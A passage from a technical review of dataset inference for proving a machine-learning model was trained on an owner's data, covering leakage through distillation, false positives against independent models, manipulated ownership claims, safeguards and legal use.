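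The p-value in Holmes also offers less protection against false accusations than it appears to. It accounts for the choice of photographs, but the classifier was trained on only one example of an independent model, the benign shadow model, and other independent models may look different. When Zhu and colleagues left out the benign model, Holmes flagged the independent CIFAR-10 model as stolen, with a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰. Holmes also flagged it when they kept the benign model but trained it on all of the owner's data, with a p-value of 10⁻⁷.

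## Models distilled from other models

Unlike a fine-tuned copy, which starts with the owner's weights, a distilled student starts with its own weights and learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it may never receive any of the owner's photographs. Those photographs can still lie unusually far from the student's decision boundaries, because it learns to put its boundaries where the teacher's are.

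### How a margin passes from teacher to student

Suppose the company's model trained on a photograph of a frog, and this pushed its boundary between "frog" and "bird" away from the photograph. A copier then queries the model with other pictures, a few of which fall in the region that "frog" gained. The model labels these "frog", or gives "frog" a slightly higher probability than an independent model would. The copier's student model has to put its own boundary beyond the same region to reproduce those outputs.

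In the linear model, a student can copy the teacher exactly. Each score is a weighted sum of *K* + *D* numbers, so a student that has the teacher's scores for *K* + *D* sufficiently varied inputs can solve for every weight. In the example with 100 signal and 900 noise dimensions, 1,000 queries would be enough, and they could be random noise. The student would have the teacher's noise weights, and so the full gap of *D*σ² between private and comparison records. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) tested this in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, using a linear teacher that had memorised random labels. Once the student had scores for about as many records as there were dimensions, it also labelled nearly all the held-out records correctly, even though the labels had no pattern it could have learned.

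Labels alone can carry much less. The linear teacher in the example classifies essentially every ordinary record correctly, so its labels are the true ones, and a student trained on fresh records with those labels is indistinguishable from an independent model. Labels reveal something about the teacher only where it makes mistakes or where the input has no right answer, such as a picture of a teapot that the model must call a frog or a truck. Random noise also has no right answer, but each label on it reveals very little. By a rough calculation, a student trained on noise with the one-pass rule would need about 8 million labels before the owner could detect it using twice as many records as are needed to detect the teacher.

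Real image classifiers can reveal their training data through a few of their predictions. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) removed near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and trained teachers and students on separate images. From the predictions for ten other images, their attack could tell with 73 per cent accuracy whether a teacher had trained on a picture of a red parrot. Only two of the ten images showed birds. The others had similar red colours, and training on the parrot had slightly raised the probability of "bird" that the model gave them. Most of the information was in that probability, which a service that returns only the top label would usually hide.

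Distillation made the average CIFAR-10 image harder to identify as part of the teacher's training data, but for 5 per cent of the images the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points. A student model cannot contain more information about that data than the answers it learned from the teacher, but training can make the information easier to find. Jagielski and colleagues had more success attacking the students than attacking the answers directly.

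How much probabilities reveal depends on a setting called temperature. A high temperature spreads probability over more labels, and a temperature near zero turns the probabilities into plain labels. Behrens and Zdeborová trained GPT-2, a small language model, to memorise 6,000 random number sequences, each with one of 1,000 random labels. They then trained students on its high-temperature probabilities for 80 per cent of the sequences. The students correctly labelled 65 per cent of the remaining sequences, compared with 0.1 per cent expected by chance. This experiment favours leakage, since teacher and student had the same architecture and there was nothing to learn but memorised facts. Jagielski and colleagues found a milder effect with ordinary CIFAR-10 images. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, lowering the temperature from 4 to 0.1 cut the share of training images detected by a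 factor of about four.

### The 2021 results by route

Maini and colleagues tested student models distilled using the owner's photographs, other people's photographs or no photographs. The table gives Δμ for Blind Walk with ten private records, and the p-value in brackets.

| How the copier made the student | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the owner's photographs | 0.778 (10⁻⁵) | 1.098 (10⁻⁵) | 0.537 (10⁻³) |
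| Data-free distillation | 0.406 (10⁻²) | 0.405 (10⁻²) | 0.512 (10⁻³) |
| Extraction, labels only | 1.006 (10⁻⁴) | 0.107 (10⁻¹) | 0.513 (10⁻³) |
| Extraction, probabilities | 1.048 (10⁻⁴) | 0.184 (10⁻¹) | 0.515 (10⁻²) |
| Extraction with random noise | – | – | 0.475 (10⁻²) |

For extraction, the copier sent 500,000 TinyImages to the CIFAR models and 50,000 of the "extra" house-number images to the SVHN model. In data-free distillation, the copier synthesised images on which teacher and student disagreed as much as possible. Random noise worked only on SVHN. On the CIFAR tasks, it produced students no better than always guessing the most common class.

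Learning from the teacher instead of the original labels weakened the trace of the owner's data on CIFAR. Models trained directly on that data with a different architecture had Δμ values of 1.400 and 1.471, compared with 0.778 and 1.098 for the distilled students, though the networks also differed in design. Surprisingly, both extracted CIFAR-10 students had a larger Δμ than the student distilled on the owner's photographs, possibly because CIFAR-10 was drawn from TinyImages and some of the queries may have closely resembled private records. When Jagielski and colleagues put near-duplicates back into their student data, the teacher's images became easier to identify.

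On each dataset, the students trained only on the teacher's labels had nearly the same Δμ as those trained on its probabilities. The linear example would suggest a large difference. But Blind Walk measures only where decision boundaries lie, and the labels may have mapped the teacher's boundaries quite well because many of the half a million TinyImages belonged to none of the ten classes.

On SVHN, Δμ is close to 0.5 for every distillation method, including the one that uses random noise, and 0.450 for a model trained directly on the photographs. A student trained on noise presumably learned less about the photographs, so Δμ seems to be a poor measure of how much a student learned about them.

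### What more records can repair

The two extracted CIFAR-100 students had p-values of about 0.1, which is inconclusive even at the 5 per cent level. Student size is an unlikely cause, because the CIFAR-100 students were wider networks than the CIFAR-10 ones. A more likely cause is that Maini and colleagues used the same TinyImages queries for both datasets. These images had been chosen for their resemblance to CIFAR-10 and may have missed many of the boundaries between CIFAR-100's hundred classes.

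If the p-value of 0.1 came from a single test, a p-value of 0.01 would take about 32 records of each kind, close to the roughly 40 needed for the student extracted with probabilities. An owner with the suspect model's weights could use MinGD, which required fewer records. It gave p-values of about 10⁻² for both students with ten records, and it reduced the number needed for the student extracted with probabilities from about 40 to 20.

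With only ten records, however, the result is not evidence of copying. The independent SVHN model also had a p-value of about 0.1, although its Δμ was −0.322. A single one-sided test with a negative difference would give a p-value above 0.5, so the harmonic mean probably lowered it.

More records can't help if the student has no gap to detect, as with the linear student that learned only correct labels. They also can't help if an independent model reacts more strongly than the copies do. This happened with the extracted CIFAR-10 students in the CLIP experiments that accompanied Holmes, where a larger sample would only have strengthened the false accusation.

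### Whether indirect use counts as training

A distilled student model can carry information from a dataset it was never trained on. Maini and colleagues' formal definition covers this case, but their coin-toss experiment draws its stolen models only from classifiers "trained on the victim's private dataset".

Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025), in *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation*, adopt the convention that everything the teacher trained on counts as training data for the student. Barbero and Gu (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, found in experiments that language models readily reproduce data from their later stages of training, and similarly conclude that distillation can be thought of as training indirectly on the original dataset. The convention ignores how much the student learned from the teacher, so a student that copied ten answers about teapots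 would count as trained on all 50,000 of the company's photographs.

Suppose the company licenses its photographs to a developer, who trains a model on them and sells access. A second firm distils that model, and dataset inference flags the student model. Whether that result is correct depends on what the person using the test wants to detect.

For the developer who owns the original model, a positive result is correct even though the second firm never saw a photograph, because the developer wants to know whether its model's knowledge ended up in the student.

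The result correctly indicates that the model contains information derived from the company's photographs, but it does not show that the model was trained on them, and it was not. The company may instead have a complaint against the developer for selling access, or no complaint at all if the licence allowed this.

Maini and colleagues suggest using the test to check whether a developer used sensitive data for purposes other than those stated when it was collected. If the model was distilled from another firm's model, how a regulator should treat a positive result depends on the rule it enforces. If the rule limits who may handle the records, a firm that only distilled another firm's model has not broken it, and the result implicates the wrong firm. If the rule requires developers to remove the influence of withdrawn records from their models, the distilled model is a proper target, and a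 test that detected only direct training would miss that model.

### Several rounds, several teachers and mixtures

A copier could distil the student into a second student, then a third. In the linear model with full scores, every copy is exact and the trace survives any number of rounds. If each round halved the gap and left the spread of the scores unchanged, it would quadruple the number of records the owner needs. A test that needed 28 private records on the teacher would need 112 after one round, 448 after two and 1,792 after three. Other researchers have proposed repeated distillation as a privacy defence, but the experiments by Jagielski and colleagues cover a single round.

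Using several teachers also weakens the trace. If a linear student learns the average score of four teachers, only one of which trained on the owner's photographs, the gap falls to a quarter of its size. The noise falls by half, because the teachers' noise weights are independent and partly cancel. The gap therefore halves relative to the noise, and the owner needs about four times as many records. A majority vote on labels would hide more of the trace, since the other three teachers could outvote the one trained on the photographs. Jagielski and colleagues point to a framework called PATE, which distils a group of teachers into one student with a provable limit on what the student can reveal.

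A developer may also mix a teacher's answers with other training data. In the linear model, the extra data adds noise around the trace, just as fine-tuning does. Jagielski and colleagues trained students on the same images as their teachers and varied the weight on the teacher's answers relative to the original labels. The students' training images were slightly easier to identify when the teacher's answers had more weight. The 2021 experiment on partial overlap mixed only photographs, so it does not show how the test would perform on a mixture of photographs and answers.

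### Language models trained on another model's outputs

Many developers now train small language models (students) on text written by larger ones (teachers). An investigator may want to know whether a student carries traces of its teacher's training data, or whether it trained on the teacher's outputs. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) treats the second question as a separate task, in which the records are questions paired with a larger model's step-by-step answers.

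Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that a teacher's training data leaves traces in its students, in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*. They randomly split a collection of instructions and answers so that teacher and student trained on separate sets of 5,500 texts, then tried seven membership attacks on students made by six distillation methods. With GPT-2 models, one of the best attacks scored a teacher's training text above an unseen one 98 per cent of the time on the teacher and about 68 per cent of the time on its largest students. To test a student by pooling these scores, an owner would need about 60 texts of each kind, as with the fine-tuned image models that had a similar success rate. Smaller students leaked less. The teachers had been heavily exposed to a small dataset, so larger training sets would probably leave weaker traces.

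Cui and colleagues found that attacks were about as accurate overall on students as on teachers in 12 pairs of published language models. But their unseen texts were newer than the models, so the attacks may have partly detected the difference in date.

Results differ on how much word-for-word recall a student inherits from its teacher. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, trained a large teacher, a distilled student and an ordinary model of the student's size on the same million web texts. The student could complete 0.07 per cent of the texts exactly, compared with 0.17 per cent for the ordinary model and 0.33 per cent for the teacher. The student inherited 18 of the 1,955 texts that the teacher had memorised and the ordinary model had not. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level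 Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, found that students memorised more than ordinary models when the task was translation. Their students saw only the 18.4 per cent of original translations that the teacher reproduced, yet by one measure memorised 57 per cent more than models of the same size trained on the full corpus.

The form of the teacher's output may explain part of the disagreement. The translation students were trained on the teacher's finished text, while Borkar and colleagues trained their main students on its probabilities. When they also trained students on finished text, those students inherited 2.7 times as many of the texts that only the teacher had memorised. Releasing only an image classifier's top answer hides information because that answer is one of a few labels, but a language model's top answer is a whole passage, which can include sentences from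 its training data.

A pooled test may still work when exact recall is low, because recall and membership signals don't always rise and fall together. Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues found that classification tasks had some of the highest recall rates but some of the weakest membership signals.

Tests for the teacher's outputs have been more successful, since the student trains on those outputs directly. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes a method that trains the suspect model further to reconstruct candidate texts. In 97.0 per cent of comparisons, the method ranked DeepSeek-R1 reasoning that a student had trained on above reasoning the student had not seen. For reasoning written by Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figure was 86.9 per cent. A teacher's owner can also watermark the teacher's outputs in advance. According to research cited in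 *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026), this leaves a detectable signature in students trained on them.

Some newer student models train on text they generate, while the teacher corrects their word probabilities. The teacher may be given confidential records, such as reference answers, that the student never receives. Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaky Students* that these students can still reveal which records the teacher was given. Measuring how well the student predicts the reference answers often fails to detect this leak, so they have the student generate new text and compare the probabilities it assigns to that text with those assigned by models trained without the records.

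The closest counterpart to dataset inference pools evidence across a teacher model's answers. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained 50 small models on a larger teacher model's reasoning and 50 on reference answers to the same questions, then measured how well each model predicted the teacher's reasoning. The test separated the two groups only weakly with one question, at a success rate of 0.67, but perfectly with 500 questions pooled. With 50 independent models for comparison, the smallest possible p-value was 1/51, or about 0.02. Paraphrasing the reasoning before training weakened the evidence, but the test still flagged every model trained on the paraphrases at the 5 per cent level.

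Chen and Du assume that the teacher's owner can find the copier's questions in its logs and that the copier's model was trained in the same way as their comparison models. Their test also addresses a narrower claim than dataset inference does. A positive result would help the teacher's owner, but not a publisher whose articles the teacher had trained on.

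## Independent models that are wrongly flagged

Suppose an honest competitor takes its own photographs of trucks and frogs, labels them and trains a model without any contact with the company's data or model. With α set at 0.01, dataset inference should flag such a model at most 1 per cent of the time. In experiments on standard benchmarks, the method has flagged honest models far more often. A dishonest owner can also cause a false positive on purpose.

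### Models trained on the other half of a dataset

A simple way to imitate an honest competitor is to split one dataset at random, treat one half as the owner's and train the competitor's model on the other. In *Defending against Model Stealing via Verifying Embedded External Features*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) did this with the CIFAR-10 training images. They trained a ResNet18 on one half and a VGG-19, which has a different structure, on the other, then tested whether each model looked stolen from the other. They also trained a second VGG-19 on a noisy copy of the first VGG-19's half.

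| Suspect model | Supposed owner's model | Accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | VGG-19 | 88.0% | 10⁻⁷ |
| VGG-19 | ResNet18 | 87.7% | 10⁻⁵ |
| VGG-19, noisy images | ResNet18 | 85.0% | 10⁻⁴ |

Dataset inference flagged all three. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn similar features from similar data, and that the noise weakened the effect by making the two halves less alike. *MOVE*, the journal version of their paper, repeats the figures and the explanation.

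A detail in the 2021 paper's appendix suggests a simpler explanation. To test whether the VGG-19 was stolen from the ResNet18, the owner should measure the VGG-19's margins on the ResNet18's training images, because those are the private records. But the appendix describes measuring each model on the half that it was itself trained on. If the final test used those measurements, it compared images that the VGG-19 was trained on with images that it wasn't, so a small p-value would be expected even if the VGG-19 was independent. The later experiment in Holmes with pretrained networks has the same design, so the same doubt may apply to it.

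The same paper reports that dataset inference did not flag two other independent models, with p-values of 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on a 20-class subset of ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 result is probably not new evidence, because all seven p-values that Li and colleagues give for dataset inference on CIFAR-10, including the one for the independent model, are identical to the MinGD results that Maini and colleagues had already published.

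Szyller and colleagues provide stronger evidence of false positives. They used the original code and changed only how they divided the data. For both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they randomly split the training images into two sets of 25,000. They trained the owner's model on one set and an independent model with the same architecture on the other, and used the benchmark's 10,000 test images as comparison records. The table gives the average Δμ over five runs using Blind Walk and ten private records, with the p-value in brackets.

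| Model | Trained on | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's model | Owner's half | 1.62 (10⁻¹⁸) | 1.80 (10⁻³⁰) |
| Independent model | Other half | 1.14 (10⁻⁸) | 0.32 (10⁻²) |
| Original control | Comparison records | −0.29 (0.46) | −0.37 (0.67) |

An average p-value of 10⁻⁸ means the test flagged the independent CIFAR-10 model in every run. If the runs were independent, a valid test with α = 0.01 would flag the model in every run once in ten billion attempts. The CIFAR-100 result is borderline.

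Requiring a larger Δμ would not solve the problem. On CIFAR-10, the independent model's Δμ was 70 per cent of that of the owner's model. It was also higher than the Δμ of every distilled or extracted CIFAR-10 student in the 2021 experiments, where the values ranged from 0.406 to 1.048. The comparison is rough because the owners' models were different, but a threshold high enough to avoid flagging the independent model would probably have missed those students too.

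The error got worse as Szyller and colleagues revealed more private records, up to 100, because the p-value fell for the independent model as well as for the owner's.

They also tried two changes to the confidence regressor on CIFAR-10. First, they doubled its comparison records by adding images from the honest developer's half, in case it had fitted the original records too closely. The independent model's Δμ fell to 0.83, but its p-value was 10⁻¹¹. Second, they gave the regressor four layers instead of two, in case it was too simple. The independent model then had a Δμ of 0.84 and a p-value of 10⁻⁷. The Δμ of the owner's model also fell, to 1.34 with the first change and 1.30 with the second.

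### Why the original control passed

The control model that passed the test in the 2021 CIFAR experiments had been trained on the comparison images. This widened its margins on those images, the opposite of what the test looks for in a stolen model.

Such a control can hide a serious fault. Suppose that something unrelated to training makes the private photographs look more like training data than the comparison photographs do. An honest competitor's model would show the difference, but training the control on the comparison photographs pushes its result the other way. In the experiments by Szyller and colleagues, the control's Δμ on CIFAR-10 was 1.43 lower than that of the independent model trained on neither group of records. (The control was also a worse classifier, with an accuracy of 64 per cent against 87, because it had fewer images to learn from.)

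Szyller and colleagues emphasise that the regressor had also trained on the control's training images. A fair control must be trained on a third set of images that neither the owner's model nor the regressor has used. The SVHN experiment on partial overlap came closer to this, and the test did not flag its honest model, so false positives are not inevitable even with the original procedure.

### A theorem about deep networks

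Szyller and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that false positives are unavoidable in deep networks, however many records the owner reveals. (Their separate result for linear models does depend on the number of records.) Let *f*ᵥ be the owner's model and *f*ᵢ an independent model with the same structure, trained on different data from the same population. Their theorem says that for any input *x* and any positive number ε, with probability at least one half,

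|E(*p*(*f*ᵥ, *x*) − *p*(*f*ᵢ, *x*))| ≤ ε

Here *p* is the score margin and E is an average. They conclude that because the two models have similar margins, a test based on margins will flag the independent model at least half the time.

This does not follow, because the theorem compares two models on the same input, while dataset inference compares two groups of inputs on the same model. Suppose the owner's model has an average margin of 5.2 on private records and 5.0 on comparison records, while the independent model averages 5.0 on both. These averages are consistent with the theorem for ε = 0.3, since the two models' averages differ by at most 0.2 on either group. But with enough records, the test would detect the gap of 0.2 in the owner's model and find no gap in the independent one.

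If ε is so small that the two models' margins are practically equal, the argument implies that the test would miss a stolen copy, not that it would flag an independent model. If the comparison is fair, an independent model's margins are not systematically larger on the private records, so its gap is zero on average. The owner's model would then have almost no gap either, and the test would return "inconclusive" for both. The theorem leads to a false accusation only if the test flags the owner's model, which requires the gap that the theorem would rule out.

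The proof also never shows that two real training runs on different data produce networks as close together as it assumes. It represents each trained network as a single common network plus random noise in the weights, with the noise small enough that no output changes by more than ε/4. Each model's margin then stays within ε/2 of the common network's, so the two models' margins are within ε of each other. This technique comes from PAC-Bayesian theory, which uses random changes to a network's weights to bound how well the network will do on new data. The experiments suggest that real networks may not be this close, since the owner's and independent models for CIFAR-100 had very different effect sizes (1.80 and 0.32) despite their shared architecture.

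The false positives are therefore an experimental finding that the theorem does not explain.

### What could cause the errors

Maini and colleagues assume in their proof that an honest model's margins have the same distribution on private and comparison records. If the records are exchangeable in this sense, a valid test will not flag honest developers' models too often, regardless of how deep networks behave.

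Suppose the owner tests ten records of each kind. There are 184,756 ways to divide these 20 records into two groups of ten. If the records are exchangeable, the owner's actual division is no more likely than any other to produce a large difference in scores, so it will be among the most extreme 1 per cent of divisions about 1 per cent of the time. This is true however similar the honest developer's data are to the owner's, as long as the developer used none of the 20 records.

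Similar data alone therefore cannot be the cause, although Li and colleagues and Szyller and colleagues both blame it. Szyller and colleagues give the example of two companies that buy synthetic financial records from the same vendor, which generates a separate set for each client. If one company tests the other's model using comparison records from a public source, the model may well react differently to the vendor's style of data than to the public records. If the comparison records came from the same vendor and neither company had trained on them, the difference should disappear.

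So in the CIFAR experiments, either the private and comparison images differed in some way other than their use in training, or something went wrong in the statistics. Several explanations are possible, and the published results allow a rough check of each.

**Combining p-values.** Taking the harmonic mean of the p-values from 100 resampled tests exaggerates the evidence, but it doesn't affect Δμ, which is the difference between mean scores. If the records were exchangeable, Δμ would average zero over many random splits. Szyller and colleagues found a Δμ of 1.14 on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of only 0.12 across five runs, so the method of combining p-values cannot fully explain that result. It may have pushed the CIFAR-100 result past the threshold. With ten records of each kind, a difference of 0.32 reaches a p-value of 0.01 in a single t-test only if the standard deviation of scores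 within each group is below about 0.28.

**Differences between the training and test images.** If the benchmark's training images were easier than its test images, any competent model would show a gap. But the gap on CIFAR-10 is too large to have arisen by chance from a random split. If scores lie between −1 and 1, two groups whose means are 1.14 apart must differ by at least 1.4 standard deviations. Randomly splitting a collection into groups of 25,000 and 10,000 would typically produce a difference of about 0.01 standard deviations.

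A difference in difficulty this large would probably also affect accuracy. Szyller and colleagues report that the independent CIFAR-10 model labelled 87 per cent of the test images correctly, but they do not give its accuracy on the owner's half. If that was also about 87 per cent, the training images were probably not much easier. The false positive shrank when they added images from the other half to the regressor's training data, which should have taught it to rely less on anything that distinguishes training images from test images. But it shrank just as much when they enlarged the regressor instead, so this is only weak evidence that such differences contributed to the false positive.

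The two random halves probably contain near-copies of each other's images, so the honest model may have trained on near-copies of some private records. These near-copies could hardly explain the CIFAR-10 result. A near-copy can change a record's score by at most 2, so shifting the average by 1.14 would require near-copies of at least 57 per cent of the private records. Barz and Denzler found that only 3.3 per cent of the test images had near-copies in the whole training set. On CIFAR-100, a shift of 0.32 would require near-copies of at least 16 per cent of the private records, whereas 10 per cent of the test images had near-copies in the training set. Both shifts would actually require more near-copies than these minimums, because near-copies of the comparison records shift the result in the opposite direction.

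Training software often crops and flips training images at random but leaves test images unchanged. If the owner's software also did this when measuring the margins, the regressor could learn the effect of cropping on the owner's model and then detect it in every other model. This would be consistent with a false positive that appears in all five random splits. Neither paper reports whether the private and comparison images were processed identically, so this explanation is possible but unconfirmed.

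The procedure in the appendix by Li and colleagues tests the wrong records, so it would make any model appear to have been trained on the owner's dataset. Szyller and colleagues describe the correct procedure, and their CIFAR-100 result suggests that they followed it. If they had tested the independent model on its own training images, its Δμ should have been close to 1.80, the value for the owner's model.

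None of this evidence settles the cause, but a three-way split would narrow it down. The researcher would divide the training images at random into one part for the owner, one for an honest developer and one for comparison, and process all three identically. The private and comparison records would then be exchangeable, so a single t-test on records that the regressor had not seen should flag the honest model at a rate close to α. If it did, the fault in the earlier experiments would lie in their comparison records or their method of combining p-values. If the test still flagged too many honest models, the procedure itself would have to contain an error. Neither Li and colleagues nor Szyller and colleagues ran this experiment.

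### Owners who cheat

An honest owner can make any of these errors. An owner who wants to accuse a rival can exploit the same weakness, for example by testing with its clearest photographs and comparing them with blurry ones.

In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied a case in which the owner slightly alters its private photographs so that its model places them unusually far from the decision boundaries. Such changes often have the same effect on other models trained on similar data. When they do, an honest competitor's model also gives the altered photographs wide margins. The comparison photographs are unaltered, so the test correctly detects a difference between the two groups, but training on the owner's data did not cause it.

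The accuser needs data similar to the honest developer's but no access to the developer's model. Liu and colleagues tried this against models for CIFAR-10, ten ImageNet classes, and CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs. For CelebA, the target was Amazon Rekognition, a commercial image-analysis service. They report effect sizes on a scale with a maximum of 100 per cent. The first two columns of results in the table come from unaltered records.

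| Dataset | Highest result for an independent model | Lowest result for a copy | Independent model, altered records |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 72.8% | 99.1–100% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 76.5% | 62.6% | 100% |
| CelebA | 20.0% | 8.2% | 99.9% (Rekognition) |

The manipulation worked in every case. With unaltered records, the result for Rekognition was 0.0 per cent, which Liu and colleagues took as a sign that Amazon had probably not trained it on CelebA.

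With unaltered records, at least one independent model on each of the three datasets appeared more likely to have been trained on the owner's data than at least one copy did, even though the copies were only fine-tuned versions of the owner's model. So no threshold could have classified all the models correctly. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the false positives that Szyller and colleagues had found.

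Their procedure may also have contributed. As they describe it, the regressor trains on the same records that the judge later uses to test the suspect model. A photograph that is easy for one model is usually easy for others, so a regressor that has learned to recognise particular photographs by their distances could also recognise them from an independent model's distances. Testing on records that the regressor has not seen avoids this.

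### Safeguards

One safeguard is to make the owner commit to its evidence early. In the scheme that Liu and colleagues analyse, the owner publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from its model, records and regressor. The code reveals nothing about these files, but if the owner changes them later, they will no longer match it. A timestamp proves when the owner published the code. The judge accepts a claim only if the commitment is older than any commitment to the suspect model.

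This prevents an owner from choosing the photographs that make a competitor's model look worst after seeing that model. It does not prevent the manipulation described above, because the owner can alter its photographs before the competitor's model exists. The results in the table already assume a timestamped commitment. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with such a timestamp, so even choosing photographs after the fact remains possible for models already on the market.

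For some other ownership tests, the judge could generate the test inputs or demand a mathematical proof that the owner generated them correctly. Liu and colleagues explain that neither approach works for dataset inference, because the owner can tamper with the training data before the procedure starts. If the judge drew records at random from a dataset the owner had committed to, the owner could not pick only the most favorable photographs, but could still have altered the whole collection beforehand.

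The most useful check for dataset inference is to run the test on models known not to have been trained on the owner's data. The judge trains several such models and rejects the claim if the owner's records make them look stolen too. This would expose altered photographs that make models in general look stolen. It would also guard against an honest owner's mistakes, such as using comparison records from a different source, even if nobody identifies the mistake.

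A dishonest accuser could try to get around this check by querying the judge's models and preparing records that don't flag them. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest that judges limit the number of disputes or charge for them. The check also depends on timestamps, because without them an accuser could design records that flag the competitor's model but not the judge's.

Developers could protect themselves from false accusations by training their models to resist small changes to images. Liu and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 against altered inputs designed for other ownership tests, but did not report the effect on dataset inference. The share of altered inputs that worked fell from 94.3 to 32.5 per cent, and the model's accuracy fell from 86.3 to 83.1 per cent. An accuser can respond by making larger changes to the images.

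Keeping the private records secret makes these checks harder. Szyller and colleagues suggest that an owner could use oblivious inference, a cryptographic technique that lets the owner query a model without revealing the inputs. This would protect medical or financial records, but it would also prevent the accused developer from noticing that someone had altered them. A neutral examiner would then have to inspect the records.

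Newer ownership tests are designed to rule out false claims. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, by choosing images so easy that unrelated models agree on them, a cheat can fool several tests that compare two models' outputs. In the paper's own method, the owner adjusts its test images until its model's responses match a signature chosen in advance, which an unrelated model is unlikely to reproduce. In the paper's experiments, this method blocked every false claim and flagged no independent models. It detects reuse of a model, but it cannot show that someone trained a new model on the owner's dataset.

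### Use in court

Maini and colleagues write that a court could examine both parties' models, and they cite a legal analysis suggesting that some model theft could fall under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Li and colleagues propose an official institution where companies would register every commercial model by a code computed from its weights file. In a dispute, its staff could demand the file that matches the code and test it with full access. *MOVE* adds that an owner could first query the model from outside as a preliminary inspection. The proposed institutions would have to be created, and Shao and colleagues write that there are still no mature legal provisions for such a verifier.

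Access to the weights would not make the comparison records fairer. Szyller and colleagues expect owners to query a suspect model without seeing its weights before deciding whether a lawsuit is worth the expense. A false positive at that stage could therefore be costly for both the owner and the accused developer.

A court would also need to know how often the test wrongly flags independent models. The chosen α gives this rate only if the private and comparison records are exchangeable. An expert witness could estimate the rate by training independent models and testing them with the owner's records. If the test flagged none of 50 such models, the true rate could still be as high as 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that the rate is at most 1 per cent, the expert would need about 300 models with no false positives. Liu and colleagues took 18 minutes to train an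 independent CIFAR-10 model on one processor, so training 300 would take about 90 hours. An expert usually could not train even one independent model comparable to a large commercial model.

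## Training methods that shrink the margin gap

Dataset inference can also miss a model that was trained on the owner's photographs, if the model's margins on them are similar to its margins on photographs outside its training set. Developers have good reasons to reduce the difference between these margins even if they aren't trying to hide what data they used, because a classifier that handles new photographs as well as its training photographs is a better product.

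### More data, augmentation and regularisation

In the linear model, a larger training set leaves the margin gap unchanged but increases the noise around it. Choquette-Choo and colleagues saw a similar trend in CIFAR-10 classifiers. Every membership attack they tried, including the one based on boundary distance, became less accurate as they enlarged the training set from 100 to 10,000 images.

Data augmentation adds altered versions of the training photographs, such as shifted or rotated copies. With 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, adding copies shifted by five pixels raised test accuracy from 49.7 to 58.7 per cent and made boundary distance a weaker signal. But because the classifier had also learned the shifted copies, an attack that checked whether shifted versions of an image kept their label became stronger. It did better than the probability-based attack did against a classifier trained without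 augmentation. An owner could use the same method by sending each photograph with 20 shifted versions. This works best if the owner guesses the size of the shift, which developers often choose according to the image resolution.

Regularisation methods discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely. Examples include dropout and ℓ2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that under most forms of regularisation, even the simple gap attack was right at least 60 per cent of the time. Only very strong ℓ2 regularisation and differential privacy (explained below) consistently reduced the leakage, and both made the classifiers noticeably less accurate. Li and Zhang likewise found that label-only attacks kept working unless the regularisation was heavy. These classifiers were small and overfitted, so they had more leakage to suppress than most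 commercial models. But Maini and colleagues used dropout on their full-size CIFAR models and still got some of their strongest results.

### Adversarially trained copies

In adversarial training, the developer replaces each training photograph with an adversarial example and teaches the model to give the right label. Companies use it to make their models harder to fool, but it also moves the decision boundaries around every training photograph, so a copier could use it to hide that a model was trained on a stolen dataset.

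Szyller and colleagues tested this by giving the copier the owner's entire dataset, the same architecture and the same training settings. The only difference was that the copier used adversarial training, which changed each pixel value by up to 10/255 (about 0.039) on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives averages over five runs with Blind Walk and ten private records.

| Model | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 Δμ (p-value) | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 Δμ (p-value) |
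|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's model | 92% | 1.59 (10⁻²¹) | 73% | 1.58 (10⁻³¹) |
| Adversarially trained on the owner's data | 86% | 0.12 (0.15) | 60% | 0.11 (0.43) |

The test did not flag either copy, even though both had trained on all the owner's photographs. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. Szyller and colleagues note that newer forms of adversarial training reduce accuracy less, and that a copier might recover some accuracy by fine-tuning on additional data.

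Revealing more records might help on CIFAR-10. If the p-value of 0.15 came from a single test, about 50 records of each kind would typically lower it to 0.01. But on both datasets, the independent models in the false-positive experiments had much higher Δμ values than these copies, so a test sensitive enough to detect the copies would probably also have flagged the independent models.

Szyller and colleagues also tried longer random walks, in case Blind Walk was stopping too early. They varied the maximum from 25 to 200 steps, but Δμ stayed between 0.09 and 0.14 on both datasets, and no average p-value fell below 0.08. (When they doubled the maximum from 50 to 100 steps, the average noise rose from 0.12 to 0.33. Doubling the maximum can at most double the length of a walk, so something else may have changed too.)

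Szyller and colleagues tested the copies using only their output labels and did not try MinGD. They also have no result for a copier who steals the model's weights, since such a copier may lack the data for adversarial training. They expect adversarial training to hide the copying if the copier extracts the model through queries, or has the weights and enough other data to distil them into a new model.

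### Whether the signal vanished or Blind Walk missed it

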